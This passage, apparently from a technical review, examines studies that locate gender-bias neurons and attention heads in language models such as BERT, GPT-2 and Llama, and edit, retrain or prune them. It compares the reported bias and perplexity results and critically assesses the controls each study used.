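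All ten runs of the single-word search chose neurons 288, 456 and 563. Each of the other neurons chosen appeared in one to six runs. The method sets neuron 456 to 1 and neuron 563 to −1 to produce "he", and swaps these values to produce "she". Neuron 288 gets a value close to −1 in both cases, so it seems to help with the flip without indicating either gender.

The researchers conclude that these neurons have no other discernible role, but the penalty for side effects covers only predictions within the template sentences, so the neurons could still matter in ordinary text. They also warn that setting a neuron to zero does not necessarily switch its function off. Zero might well be neutral for neuron 456, where it is halfway between "he" and "she", but there is no obvious reason to consider it neutral for neuron 288.

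### Integrated gap gradients

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, scored neurons with gradients and set the highest-scoring ones to zero. They studied two gap-filling models, BERT and RoBERTa, and defined a neuron as one coordinate inside a feed-forward layer. They compared the probabilities of "female" and "male" in the gap after prompts such as "The Gender of this lonely person is". They combined 17 templates with 600 adjectives to make 10,200 prompts about gender. These prompts test whether the model links flattering and unflattering adjectives with one gender, and they don't mention occupations.

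Their score, called integrated gap gradients or IG², is

IG²(*w*) = *w̄* × ∫₀¹ ( ∂ | *P*(*d*₁ | *αw̄*) − *P*(*d*₂ | *αw̄*) | / ∂*w* ) *dα*

*P*(*d*₁) and *P*(*d*₂) are the probabilities of the two words, and *w̄* is the neuron's normal activation. The method raises the activation from zero (*α* = 0) to its normal value (*α* = 1) and adds up the resulting changes in the gap between the two probabilities. The researchers approximate the integral in 20 steps.

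Adding up the small changes in the gap gives the total change. If the gap is 0.30 at the neuron's normal value and 0.22 at zero (numbers invented for illustration), the exact score is 0.08. IG² therefore uses gradients to estimate a causal effect, which is how much the gap would shrink if only this neuron were set to zero. This differs from a natural indirect effect mainly in the replacement value, since mediation analysis replaces the neuron's value with the one it takes under a changed input. Like the single-neuron effects of Vig and colleagues, the score doesn't account for how neurons combine.

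Liu and colleagues set a neuron to zero if its score is at least 20% of the highest score. Because this threshold is relative, at least one neuron always passes it, however small the bias. For gender bias in BERT, an average of only 1.09 neurons passed, so the top neuron usually scored more than five times as high as any other.

To check the selection, the researchers used FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that another group had trained on anti-stereotypical text. For gender with negative adjectives, setting the selected neurons to zero reduced the gap by 23%, and doubling their activation increased it by 29%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made little difference. This is good evidence that the method finds neurons that affect the gap, although more than three quarters of the gap remained after those neurons were set to zero.

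On StereoSet, BERT's stereotype score fell from 56.9 to 52.8, where 50 is ideal, and RoBERTa's fell from 62.5 to 57.4. That removes about 60% of BERT's excess over 50 and 40% of RoBERTa's. The language modelling scores fell by less than one point. These results combine all of StereoSet's categories, so they don't show how much of the improvement concerns gender.

The paper also tests a simpler alternative, which uses ordinary integrated gradients to find the neurons that contribute to either of the two words and sets them all to zero. This lowered RoBERTa's stereotype score further, to 53.8, but also cut its language modelling score from 91.7 to 30.6. Many neurons help a model produce "female" or "male", far more than are responsible for the difference between them.

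The selected neurons depend heavily on the stereotype but hardly on the wording of the prompt. For ethnicity in BERT, the method selected an average of 14.6 neurons for each combination of two groups and a type of adjective. About 11 of these stayed the same when only the template changed, while different combinations shared only 0.34 neurons on average. Fixing social bias in general would therefore require finding the neurons for each stereotype separately.

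Most of the neurons are in the top three of the 12 layers, whereas Vig and colleagues found the strongest effects in GPT-2 near the word embedding. At least part of this difference probably arises because Vig and colleagues changed neurons at the occupation word, where gender information enters the model, while Liu and colleagues changed them at the gap, where the model makes its prediction.

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024) applied gradient-based selection to instruction-following models and called the method bias neuron elimination. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) adapts gradient scoring to conversations. It takes each neuron's highest score across the words of an input and averages it over several phrasings of the same instruction, so that the ranking does not depend on one phrasing. It also separates a neuron's influence in the current turn from influence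 carried over from earlier turns, then masks the selected neurons. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) instead strengthens neurons that it associates with the model's knowledge of what bias is. These last two methods act while the model is running, so their effect disappears when someone runs the model without them.

### Fifty neurons in larger models

In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) worked with five models of seven or eight billion parameters. They counted 483,328 neurons in Llama-7B, including units in the attention heads as well as the feed-forward layers. Switching off each neuron separately to measure its effect would take too much computation, so they first selected candidates using a score that needs less.

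Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input, to the running vector at a word. The researchers convert the running vector directly into word probabilities, with and without the neuron's contribution, and compare the two:

importance = log *p*(word | with the neuron) − log *p*(word | without it)

This measures how far the neuron pushes towards a word such as "woman" at its own layer, but not what later layers do with that contribution. The researchers take the 50 highest-scoring feed-forward neurons and the 50 highest-scoring attention neurons. They then add the 50 lower-layer feed-forward neurons whose vectors most strongly activate the chosen attention neurons.

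From these 150 candidates they exclude neurons that act mainly at the marker that begins every input, for reasons given below. They then switch off the remaining candidates one at a time, measure the effect on bias prompts and on arithmetic problems, and keep 50 to edit. The final choice therefore rests on measured effects, as in mediation analysis, but each neuron is set to zero rather than to its value on a second sentence. They never run this test on a neuron that is important for bias but scores low in the first round.

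The bias prompts come from CommonWords, a dataset the researchers made from 500 everyday words for traits, actions, professions, hobbies and colours. For example, the method finds a neuron in layer 11 of Llama-7B that affects gendered words. When its coefficient is positive, the neuron makes "herself", "woman" and "actress" more probable and "himself" and "male" less probable. A negative coefficient does the opposite. The coefficient is 0.15 after "The nurse is a" and −0.04 after "The guard is a".

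This neuron promotes words that are female by definition, but it responds to "nurse", which is female only by stereotype. This is some evidence that the same neurons process both kinds of gender, which Vig and colleagues left open. If so, switching the neuron off could also make the model worse at handling words like "actress". Yu and Ananiadou did not test for this.

Some neurons in the first few layers respond strongly to the marker at the start of the input, and two of them rank among the ten most important neurons for gender bias. When the researchers set just these two to zero, Llama-7B's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 31.5% in reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% in arithmetic. Its answer to "3+5=" changed from 8 to 1. A neuron can contribute strongly to biased predictions simply because it contributes to almost every prediction. Averaging over 1,000 prompts did not remove these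 neurons from the ranking, so the method explicitly excludes the marker's position.

The table compares the original models, the same models with 50 edited neurons, and versions fine-tuned on 1,000 reversed examples such as "The nurse is a man". The StereoSet figure is the combined score, and higher is better. The pronoun gap is the difference in the model's uncertainty between paired sentences, and lower is better. ARC is a set of school science questions.

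| Model | StereoSet (original / edited / fine-tuned) | Pronoun gap (original / edited / fine-tuned) | ARC accuracy, % (original / edited / fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 58.5 / 61.6 / 65.3 | 0.95 / 0.81 / 0.63 | 70.7 / 70.5 / 62.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 / 61.0 / 65.3 | 1.16 / 1.05 / 0.88 | 73.2 / 72.6 / 67.7 |
| Llama2-7B | 58.9 / 58.9 / 59.8 | 1.02 / 0.84 / 0.81 | 70.2 / 69.6 / 66.1 |
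| Llava-7B | 60.0 / 60.3 / 61.8 | 1.17 / 1.10 / 1.06 | 74.2 / 73.5 / 71.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 59.9 / 61.4 / 70.5 | 0.98 / 0.79 / 0.66 | 76.5 / 74.0 / 70.4 |

The paper calls the pronoun test WinoGender but credits it to Zhao and colleagues, who made WinoBias. The test also has 1,165 sentence pairs, while Winogender has only 720 sentences, so the test is probably a version of WinoBias.

Editing the neurons produces small gains, reducing the pronoun gap by 6% to 19% and improving the StereoSet score by at most 3.1 points. Fine-tuning reduces bias more in every model on both tests, but it lowers ARC scores by 2.3 to 8.1 points, compared with 0.2 to 2.5 points for neuron editing. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that their method offers the best balance, which is reasonable if the main concern is preserving the model's abilities.

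Everyday physical reasoning, reading comprehension and arithmetic also changed little after editing. The arithmetic result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers used arithmetic problems to choose the neurons.

They also edited 50 neurons chosen by each of three simpler rules. One rule picks feed-forward neurons that push directly towards the predicted word, and editing these had almost no effect on bias or ability. Whether removing 50 neurons lowers the bias scores therefore depends on which ones are removed. They didn't test randomly chosen neurons, which would have been the more natural control.

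A good bias score means little unless the model has also kept its other abilities. The rule that picks the neurons with the largest coefficients reduced Vicuna's pronoun gap from 1.16 to 0.13, the lowest value in the paper for that model, but ARC accuracy fell from 73.2% to 22.8%, about what guessing would give. The gap probably shrank because the model could no longer process either of the paired sentences well. Even StereoSet's combined score can miss this kind of damage. The highest score for Llama-7B, 70.4, came from a version with 25.4% accuracy on ARC and 2.0% in arithmetic.

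### Neurons chosen by how they respond to text

Recording activations takes much less computation than testing every neuron's effect. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) uses recorded activations to choose feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. It compares each neuron's activity on one category of sentence (feminine, masculine or gender-neutral) with its activity on the other two. The score combines the difference in average activation relative to the spread of activations, the difference in the odds that the neuron is active, and the proportional difference in average activation. A neuron qualifies for a category only if its response to that category is clearly stronger than to the others.

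The researchers then asked the models to rewrite sentences in a given gender. When the target was feminine, for example, they switched off the neurons for masculine and neutral text and left the feminine ones active. They measured the proportions of feminine, masculine and neutral words in the output and compared them with those from the unmodified model given the same request. If they had selected the right neurons, the proportion of feminine words should stay the same or rise, and the other two should fall.

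On the larger of the two datasets, the proportion of feminine words in Qwen's output rose by 0.17 percentage points when the target was feminine, while masculine words fell by 0.04 points and neutral words by 0.09. This method never changed a proportion by as much as one percentage point. Such changes are a little less negligible than they sound, because the sentences are only about 20 words long, so correcting one word in every tenth sentence would change the proportion by only half a point. Two earlier activation-based methods produced larger changes, but often in the wrong direction. One of them lowered the proportion of feminine words by 4 points when the target was feminine.

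None of the methods worked properly for neutral text on the smaller dataset, and in Llama the new method lowered the proportion of neutral words on the larger dataset too. Human ratings were more favourable overall. Two annotators judged that 85% and 87% of the rewrites had the intended gender without the intervention, and 99% and 94% with it. One annotator's rating for preserving the meaning rose from 98% to 100%, while the other's fell from 93% to 86%.

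This experiment tests whether a model can follow an explicit request for a gender, so it is not a test of bias. The sentences in the larger dataset also state the gender, with a pronoun and a word such as "actress", so the neurons may respond mainly to factual gender.

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, chose neurons by the difference in their response to paired prompts. An example is "A man approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed", paired with the same text about a woman. For each feed-forward neuron, they average its activation over the words of each prompt and take the absolute difference:

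BiasScore = average over prompt pairs of | mean activation on prompt 1 − mean activation on prompt 2 |

The absolute value discards the direction of the difference, so a neuron that is more active for "man" gets the same score as one that is more active for "woman" by the same amount. More importantly, the score does not include the model's output, so it doesn't show whether a neuron makes the continuation more or less stereotypical.

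The researchers set the selected neurons to zero in models of up to three billion parameters. Bias rose in some cases and fell in others, and the direction could reverse as they removed more neurons. They attribute this to the mix of neurons that push towards the stereotype and neurons that push against it, and suggest that future work score the direction of each neuron's response. They contrast their results with those of Voria and colleagues, who used gradients to find neurons that push BERT towards a specific stereotyped answer. Voria and colleagues set one to three of these neurons to zero for each stereotype, which consistently made the model less confident in that answer.

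The one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 kept 99.49% of its performance in reasoning and general knowledge after at most 40 neurons were removed. Martra and colleagues take this to confirm that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits. That conclusion seems too strong, because 40 neurons are about 0.03% of the total, and the method can also favor neurons with little structural importance, whose removal should do little harm anyway.

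Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, compared selecting neurons by activation frequency with selecting them by gradients in the same three models. They covered four languages (English, Chinese, German and Filipino) and seven kinds of bias, including gender.

Their frequency method counts how often each feed-forward neuron is active on sentences with each kind of bias, such as gender or age bias, and on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. It selects neurons that are often active on one kind of biased text and seldom on anything else. The researchers acknowledge that some of these neurons may respond to style, because the biased sentences come from CrowS-Pairs, which is written in a different style from Wikipedia.

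For the gradient method, they adapted IG² to prompts such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", where "women" is the stereotypical answer and "men" the alternative. They left the absolute value out of the formula, so a high score means that a neuron pushes the model towards the stereotypical answer, not just that it widens the gap between the two answers.

They measured bias with BBQ, a test that describes a situation involving two people and asks a question the description doesn't answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The score is

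bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotypical answers / all answers other than "unknown" − 1)

If a model is right 40% of the time and 80% of its other answers are stereotypical, its score is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The table shows the scores before and after setting the selected neurons to zero. It also shows the effect of the gradient-based selection on a multilingual test of general knowledge.

| Model | Bias, original | Bias, frequency selection | Bias, gradient selection | Knowledge test, before → after gradient selection |
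|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.535 → 0.432 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.571 → 0.527 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.410 → 0.395 |

Selecting neurons by gradient reduced bias more than selecting them by activation frequency in every model. This is expected, since only the gradient method, IG², estimates a neuron's effect on the answer. The most impressive result was an 85% reduction in Llama, but Llama also lost about a fifth of its score on the knowledge test. That damage may explain some of the reduction, because a model that picked at random among the three BBQ answers would have a bias score of zero. Olmo's 26% reduction is smaller but more convincing, because its knowledge score fell by only 1.5 points.

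The bias scores also cover only the 150 stereotypes on which each original model was most biased. Scores chosen for being extreme tend to move back towards the average after any disturbance, and the main comparison has no control using randomly chosen neurons to show how large this effect is. The scores combine all seven kinds of bias, but the German questions are only about gender. Among the languages tested, bias fell most in German for Llama and Gemma, and least in German for Olmo.

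Gamboa and colleagues selected 500 neurons for each kind of bias. The sets for gender shared, on average, between 35% and 44% of their neurons with the sets for other biases. Suppressing the neurons selected for gender would therefore probably also affect how the model treats nationality or class.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) argues that neurons and attention heads are the wrong units for this kind of work, because many are polysemantic and hard to interpret. It uses a sparse autoencoder instead. This second network, trained on the language model's activations, rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that human evaluators found such features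 far easier to interpret than raw activations.

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) is a method for correcting a classifier that relies on irrelevant information. For example, it can be applied to a classifier that predicts someone's profession from a text about them. If most of the nurses in the training data are women and most of the doctors are men, the classifier can do well by detecting gender, but it may fail on a text about a male nurse.

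SHIFT first finds the features that causally affect the classifier's answer, as in mediation analysis. A person then examines these features and removes those they judge irrelevant to the task, such as a feature that detects feminine pronouns. Marks and colleagues report that this improves the classifier's performance under conditions that differ from those of its training data. This human review could have caught the two neurons that ruined Llama-7B's arithmetic, since a person would have had no reason to label them as gender detectors.

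Some neurons are interpretable too. The neuron in layer 11 of Llama-7B is clearly related to gender, and a person could have identified it from the words it promotes. But Yu and Ananiadou could make little sense of the two general neurons this way, and even a recognizable gender neuron may have other functions. Sparse autoencoder features should be less likely to combine several functions, but Martra and colleagues worked with neurons because training a sparse autoencoder takes considerable computing power.

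The profession classifier is also an easier case than a language model, which needs factual gender to predict pronouns. The classifier's task doesn't require gender, so SHIFT can remove stereotypical and factual gender together.

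## Retraining or altering the attention heads found

Information about "nurse" can reach the end of "The nurse said that" only through attention heads, so they are a natural place to intervene. Vig and colleagues found that a few heads accounted for most of the effect of swapping a pronoun, but did not change the model. Chintam and colleagues located heads in GPT-2 small with mediation analysis and two related methods, retrained only those heads on gender-balanced text, and compared the result with retraining other parts of the model.

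### Three ways to choose ten heads

All three methods take a Professions prompt and its counterpart with "man" or "woman", and swap a head's whole output at the last word. Vig and colleagues had swapped only attention weights, at a pronoun in coreference sentences.

These counterparts again mix factual gender with the stereotype, a problem mostly absent from the earlier attention experiments. Some of the selected heads may therefore pass on only factual gender.

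For mediation analysis, the researchers used top-k selection and stopped at ten heads, because the effects quickly become small after that.

Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), a method by Conmy and colleagues, treats the model as a graph. The nodes are heads, MLPs and embeddings, and each edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. ACDC goes through the edges, replacing the value each one carries with its value from the other sentence. If this changes the gap between the probabilities of the two pronouns by less than 0.01, it deletes the edge. The remaining edges form a circuit, which shows which components matter and how they connect. ACDC was by far the least efficient of the three methods.

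DiffMask+, which Chintam and colleagues developed themselves, searches for a whole group of heads at once. It applies the kind of mask that De Cao and colleagues used on neurons to the 144 heads, but takes the replacement values from the counterpart sentence instead of learning them. Training adjusts a single mask for the whole dataset to make this loss small:

loss = *p̃*(stereotypical) / *p̃*(anti-stereotypical) + *λ* · (expected number of nonzero mask values − 10) + KL(*p* ‖ *p̃*)

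Here *p* is the original model's prediction and *p̃* the masked model's. The first term is the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities. For "The nurse said that" it starts at about 7.2 and falls as the mask makes "he" more likely. The second term limits the number of heads. Training raises the multiplier *λ* while the mask uses more than ten heads, which increases the penalty for each extra head. The third term, the KL divergence, penalizes changes to the model's predictions as a whole, so it discourages selecting heads that shift the pronoun only by disrupting the model's other predictions. The other two methods have no such penalty. After 200 passes through the data, the researchers selected the ten heads with the highest expected mask values.

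All three methods chose five of the same heads, far more than the average of about 0.05 that three random sets of ten would share. But the methods used the same prompts and swaps, and almost the same outcome measure. Their agreement therefore suggests that the choice of algorithm matters little, but it is weaker evidence of whether other sentences would lead to the same heads. Most of the heads are in the last four of the model's 12 layers, whereas Vig and colleagues found theirs in the middle layers.

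### Retraining the heads on balanced sentences

The researchers then fine-tuned only the ten heads, which together have less than 2% of the model's parameters. They used the balanced version of BUG, a collection of natural sentences with gendered pronouns. This version has 25,844 sentences and equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The training objective was ordinary next-word prediction, with no term for bias. They trained on 90% of the sentences, used the rest to decide when to stop, and ran each experiment five times.

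In the table, each bias score is the proportion of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical version, so a score of 0.50 would be unbiased. The CrowS-Pairs scores use the gender pairs from a revised edition that corrects faults in the original. The WinoBias scores use the half of the test in which grammar alone determines whom the pronoun refers to. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia articles.

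| Parts retrained | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2 small) | 23.7 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Whole model | 34.2 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Whole ACDC circuit | 32.9 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All attention layers | 28.2 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Last four attention layers | 26.7 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Ten random heads | 27.7 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
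| Heads from mediation analysis | 27.6 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Heads from ACDC | 27.6 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Heads from DiffMask+ | 27.8 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The results for mediation analysis and ACDC are identical on every measure in the paper, even in the more precise figures for percentage changes, although the two methods can't have chosen the same set of heads. Of the ten heads DiffMask+ chose, four were chosen by neither of the other methods and five by both, so only one of the two can have chosen the tenth. Perhaps one row of results is a copy of the other. It seems safest to count them as one result.

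Retraining the located heads reduced all three bias scores slightly. On CrowS-Pairs, retraining the heads found by DiffMask+ removed about three eighths of the excess over 0.50, and retraining those found by mediation analysis removed about a quarter. On Professions, the test used to find the heads, the excess fell from 0.34 to 0.31 or 0.32, and GPT-2 still gave the stereotypical pronoun a higher probability in more than four fifths of the prompts.

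This score can miss an improvement because it counts only which pronoun is more probable, not by how much. If retraining had reduced the preference for "she" after "nurse" from 7:1 to 2:1, the score for that prompt would not have changed. Chintam and colleagues used the ratio of probabilities to choose the heads but did not report it after retraining.

### Random heads and whole layers

Retraining the located heads raised perplexity by about 17%, and retraining the whole model raised it by 44%. The smaller increase is an advantage of narrow interventions, as the paper claims, but it doesn't depend on finding the right heads, because retraining ten random heads raised perplexity just as much. The number of heads also made little difference, since retraining all the attention layers raised perplexity only slightly further, to 28.2. The large increases came when training also changed MLPs and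 embeddings, in the whole model and in the full ACDC circuit. Narrow interventions therefore keep perplexity lower by leaving most of the parameters unchanged, and the parameters outside the attention layers seem to matter most.

CrowS-Pairs gives the best evidence that the choice of heads matters. Only retraining the located heads improved the score. It stayed at 0.58 after retraining random heads, and also after retraining the last four attention layers, whose 48 heads include most of the located ones, so retraining late layers in general was not enough. The located heads' improvement was statistically significant, but the test compares the five training runs with the original model. It shows that another run would probably give a similar score on these sentences, but it doesn't measure whether the improvement extends to new ones. With the original edition's 262 gender pairs, a change of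 0.03 would be only about eight pairs.

On WinoBias, retraining the located heads worked no better than retraining random ones, and perhaps slightly worse (0.62 against 0.61). Neither change was significant. The last four attention layers and the whole model both reached 0.60, which was significant. On Professions, the last four layers did at least as well as any located set. If these were the only two tests, it would make sense to retrain the late attention layers and skip the search for heads, especially as retraining those layers also raised perplexity the least.

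Chintam and colleagues suggest that the tests give different results because they measure different kinds of bias, which may depend on different components. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why heads chosen on Professions helped more on the varied sentences of CrowS-Pairs than on WinoBias, when Professions and WinoBias are both about occupations. The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

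Retraining does not seem to have damaged the model's handling of factual gender. BLiMP is a grammar test that measures how often a model gives the correct sentence of a pair the higher probability. On the part that tests gender agreement, such as whether "herself" matches the person it refers to, the original model scored 0.95 and the versions with retrained heads scored 0.95 or 0.96. Overall accuracy on BLiMP fell from 0.80 to 0.77 or 0.78, about as much as when randomly chosen heads were retrained.

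### Removing directions from a head's output

Another approach changes a head's output while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) tried this on BERT, GPT-2 and their smaller versions, DistilBERT and DistilGPT-2, using a method called ROBIN that ranks heads with gradients. *Bias A-head?* (2023) had already used gradients to identify biased heads, and Jahan cites it as evidence that bias is concentrated in a small number of heads.

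ROBIN uses 1,584 pairs made from WinoBias by replacing every gendered pronoun with its opposite. For each sentence, it measures how strongly the model's loss on the pronoun responds to small changes in a head's attention weights. Call this number *g*. The head's score is

*F* = *z*(average of *g*) + *z*(average of *g*²)

where *z* puts the two averages on a common scale. The plain average favours heads that respond on many pairs, and the average of squares favours heads that respond strongly on a few. In practice the two averages produce similar rankings. Any two of the top-20 lists, including the combined one, share at least 15 heads.

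The score averages over the two versions of each sentence rather than comparing them, so a head that matters equally for predicting "he" and "she" can rank at the top. Some highly ranked heads may therefore matter for predicting pronouns but have nothing to do with treating the two genders differently. Jahan does not claim that the ranking provides a causal explanation.

Next, ROBIN looks for the part of each head's output to remove. It records the output at the pronoun in both versions of up to 400 pairs and subtracts one from the other. A singular value decomposition then finds the four directions in which these differences are largest. If the rows of *V* are these directions, the head's output *x* becomes

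*x*′ = *x* − *V*ᵀ*Vx*

The subtracted term is the part of the output that lies along the four directions. A head's output in GPT-2 has 64 dimensions, so the subtraction leaves 60 of them, whereas switching the head off would remove all 64.

The table compares ROBIN with switching off the 20 heads that have the highest average gradient. The gap is the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of the two pronouns. Jahan scored perplexity differently for the BERT models and used shorter passages than other studies do, so the perplexity figures are comparable only within a row.

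| Model | Gap (original / heads off / ROBIN) | Perplexity (original / heads off / ROBIN) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46.0 / 20.7 / 19.1 | 12.1 / 13.4 / 12.0 |
| DistilBERT | 10.8 / 2.2 / 2.5 | 13.6 / 25.2 / 14.5 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 / 10.5 / 9.8 | 71.4 / 96.3 / 75.6 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 / 4.5 / 7.0 | 126.2 / 311.9 / 135.3 |

ROBIN reduced the gap by 36% in GPT-2 and by more than half in the other models, and perplexity never rose by more than 7.2%. Switching the heads off reduced the gap by similar amounts, except in DistilGPT-2, where it reduced the gap by more but more than doubled perplexity. Because the rankings overlap so much, most of this difference must come from what the methods do to the heads. This is good evidence that a head can often keep its other functions if a fix removes only part of its output. The extra computation made the models 7% to 11% slower.

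It is less certain whether the method reduced bias. Suppose a model gave "he" a probability of 30% and "she" 10%, a gap of 20 points. If an intervention halved both probabilities, the gap would fall to 10 points, but "he" would still be three times as probable. Perplexity barely changed, so general damage to the model is unlikely, but pronouns are a small share of ordinary text, so a drop in their probabilities alone could have little effect on perplexity. The gap is also measured without regard to which pronoun is stereotypical, so a model that favoured "he" after every occupation would have a large gap.

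The four directions come from comparing "he" with "she", so they also represent factual gender. The model needs a pronoun's gender to work out whom the pronoun refers to. Removing the directions may weaken a head's ability to track that gender, though Jahan did not test this.

ROBIN used the same WinoBias data to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result, a weakness Jahan acknowledges. On StereoSet, which was not used to choose the heads, the overall stereotype score moved away from 50 in BERT (54.8 to 55.8), GPT-2 (60.2 to 61.7) and DistilGPT-2 (61.9 to 62.6). This score combines all of StereoSet's categories, so it does not isolate gender bias, but it gives no evidence that the improvement extends beyond WinoBias. Jahan calls the work a pilot study, and it did not include significance tests or apply the same treatment to randomly chosen heads.

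### Switching off heads for fairness

The simplest option is to switch heads off permanently, which is called pruning. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2023) introduces FASP, a method that tries to avoid damaging the model by first protecting its most important heads.

They define gender bias quite differently from the studies of pronouns. They give the model prompts that mention a group, such as "I'm a trans girl", and have a classifier rate the toxicity of the continuation from 0 to 1. The groups are binary, cisgender, non-binary, queer and transgender people. The bias score adds up how far each group's toxicity is from the groups' average. With two groups at 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2. The score does not measure whether a model links nurses with women.

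FASP removes each head in turn and measures two effects:

*z*_bias = bias with the head − bias without it

*z*_ppl = perplexity with the head − perplexity without it

FASP doesn't prune the heads whose removal worsens perplexity most. In five of the six models tested, the best results came from protecting 30% of the heads, which is about 43 of GPT-2 small's 144. FASP ranks the rest by *z*_bias and prunes those whose removal reduces bias most. Like Vig and colleagues' top-k selection, it scores each head separately. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that removing several heads together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

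Gender bias fell by between 8% in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and 39.5% in the smaller of two GPT-Neo models. Ranking heads by bias alone usually reduced bias further, but often raised perplexity unacceptably. Standard pruning methods, which remove the heads with the smallest weights or gradients, did not reliably reduce bias. In three small models, removing the heads chosen for gender bias also reduced bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation. Bias about religion rose slightly in DistilGPT-2.

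*Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid et al., 2025) searched for sets of heads instead of ranking heads individually. Llama 2 has 1,024 heads, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets, and testing each one took about 13 minutes. The researchers therefore tested about 27,500 random sets and trained two small networks to predict the model's bias and perplexity for any other set. The networks can evaluate almost 3,000 sets per second. Collecting the data and training the networks took about 1,900 GPU hours.

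The search uses simulated annealing, starting from a random set of heads and repeatedly adding or removing one. It always accepts a change that lowers a weighted sum of predicted bias and perplexity. If a change raises the sum by Δ, the search accepts it with probability *e*^(−Δ/*T*), where the temperature *T* falls over time. Early on, this lets the search move away from a set that is better than similar sets but may not be the best overall. As *T* falls, the search settles on one set. The researchers then prune the chosen heads from the real model and measure its actual bias and perplexity.

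The table shows bias and then perplexity for each method. The random results are the best that Dasu and colleagues found when pruning up to 20% of the heads at random.

| Model | Original | FASP | Attention Pruning | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 / 65.3 | 0.310 / 78.2 | 0.288 / 74.9 | 0.333 / 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 / 43.6 | 0.270 / 58.1 | 0.255 / 52.1 | 0.292 / 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 / 35.6 | 0.221 / 47.2 | 0.241 / 41.9 | 0.168 / 54 million |
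| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435 / 17.4 | 0.339 / 19.4 | 0.285 / 18.5 | 0.406 / 17.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.446 / 11.7 | 0.288 / 13.2 | 0.264 / 13.2 | 0.379 / 14.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.400 / 6.8 | 0.342 / 6.8 | 0.316 / 7.2 | 0.377 / 9.5 |

Attention Pruning beat FASP on both measures in four of the six models. FASP looks better here than in its original paper, probably because Dasu and colleagues chose the pruning rate that gave it the lowest bias for each model. In GPT-J, Attention Pruning reduced bias by 41% and raised perplexity by 13%.

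The choice of heads may matter less in the smaller models. In GPT-2, removing the best random set of heads reduced bias by 27%, compared with 33% for FASP, at about the same perplexity. Most of FASP's improvement there may come from removing any heads at all, although picking the best of several random sets makes random removal look better than it usually is. The difference is much clearer in GPT-J, where the best random set reduced bias by 15% and FASP by 35%.

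The lowest bias in the table, 0.168, belongs to a model with a perplexity of 54 million, which can only be producing nonsense. The researchers note that meaningless text has low bias by default, because a classifier rates it about equally harmless whichever group the prompt mentions. Milder damage to a model could also lower its bias score. If pruning halved the toxicity of every continuation, the two groups at 0.6 and 0.8 would fall to 0.3 and 0.4, and the bias score would halve too, although one group's text would still be a third more toxic than the other's.

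### A replication in larger models

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined these problems in two chat models, Qwen-2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Alam reproduces DiffHeads, a method by Han and colleagues that uses questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and as fair if it declines or hedges. DiffHeads scores each head separately on unfair and fair answers, then switches off the heads that score high only on unfair ones.

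Alam switched off ten heads at a time and asked 80 new questions about eight pairs of groups. The method's description was ambiguous, so he tested two interpretations of it on each model. In Qwen, the share of unfair answers rose from 76% to 78% under one interpretation and to 87% under the other. In Llama, it rose from 71% to 80% under one. It appeared to fall to 58% under the other, but 25 of the 80 answers no longer fitted either category, and counting them as "not unfair" would have made the fall look even larger. Alam attributed this result to damage to the model and excluded it.

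He also switched off ten random sets of heads in each model, drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. Among the sets that left the model working properly, the unfair share ranged from 64% to 100% in Qwen and from 60% to 89% in Llama. If he had tested only one random set, his conclusion about the selected heads would have depended heavily on which set he drew. This variation also weakens the comparison with random heads in GPT-2 small, because Chintam and colleagues describe only one set of ten heads and did not match it to the late layers of the located heads.

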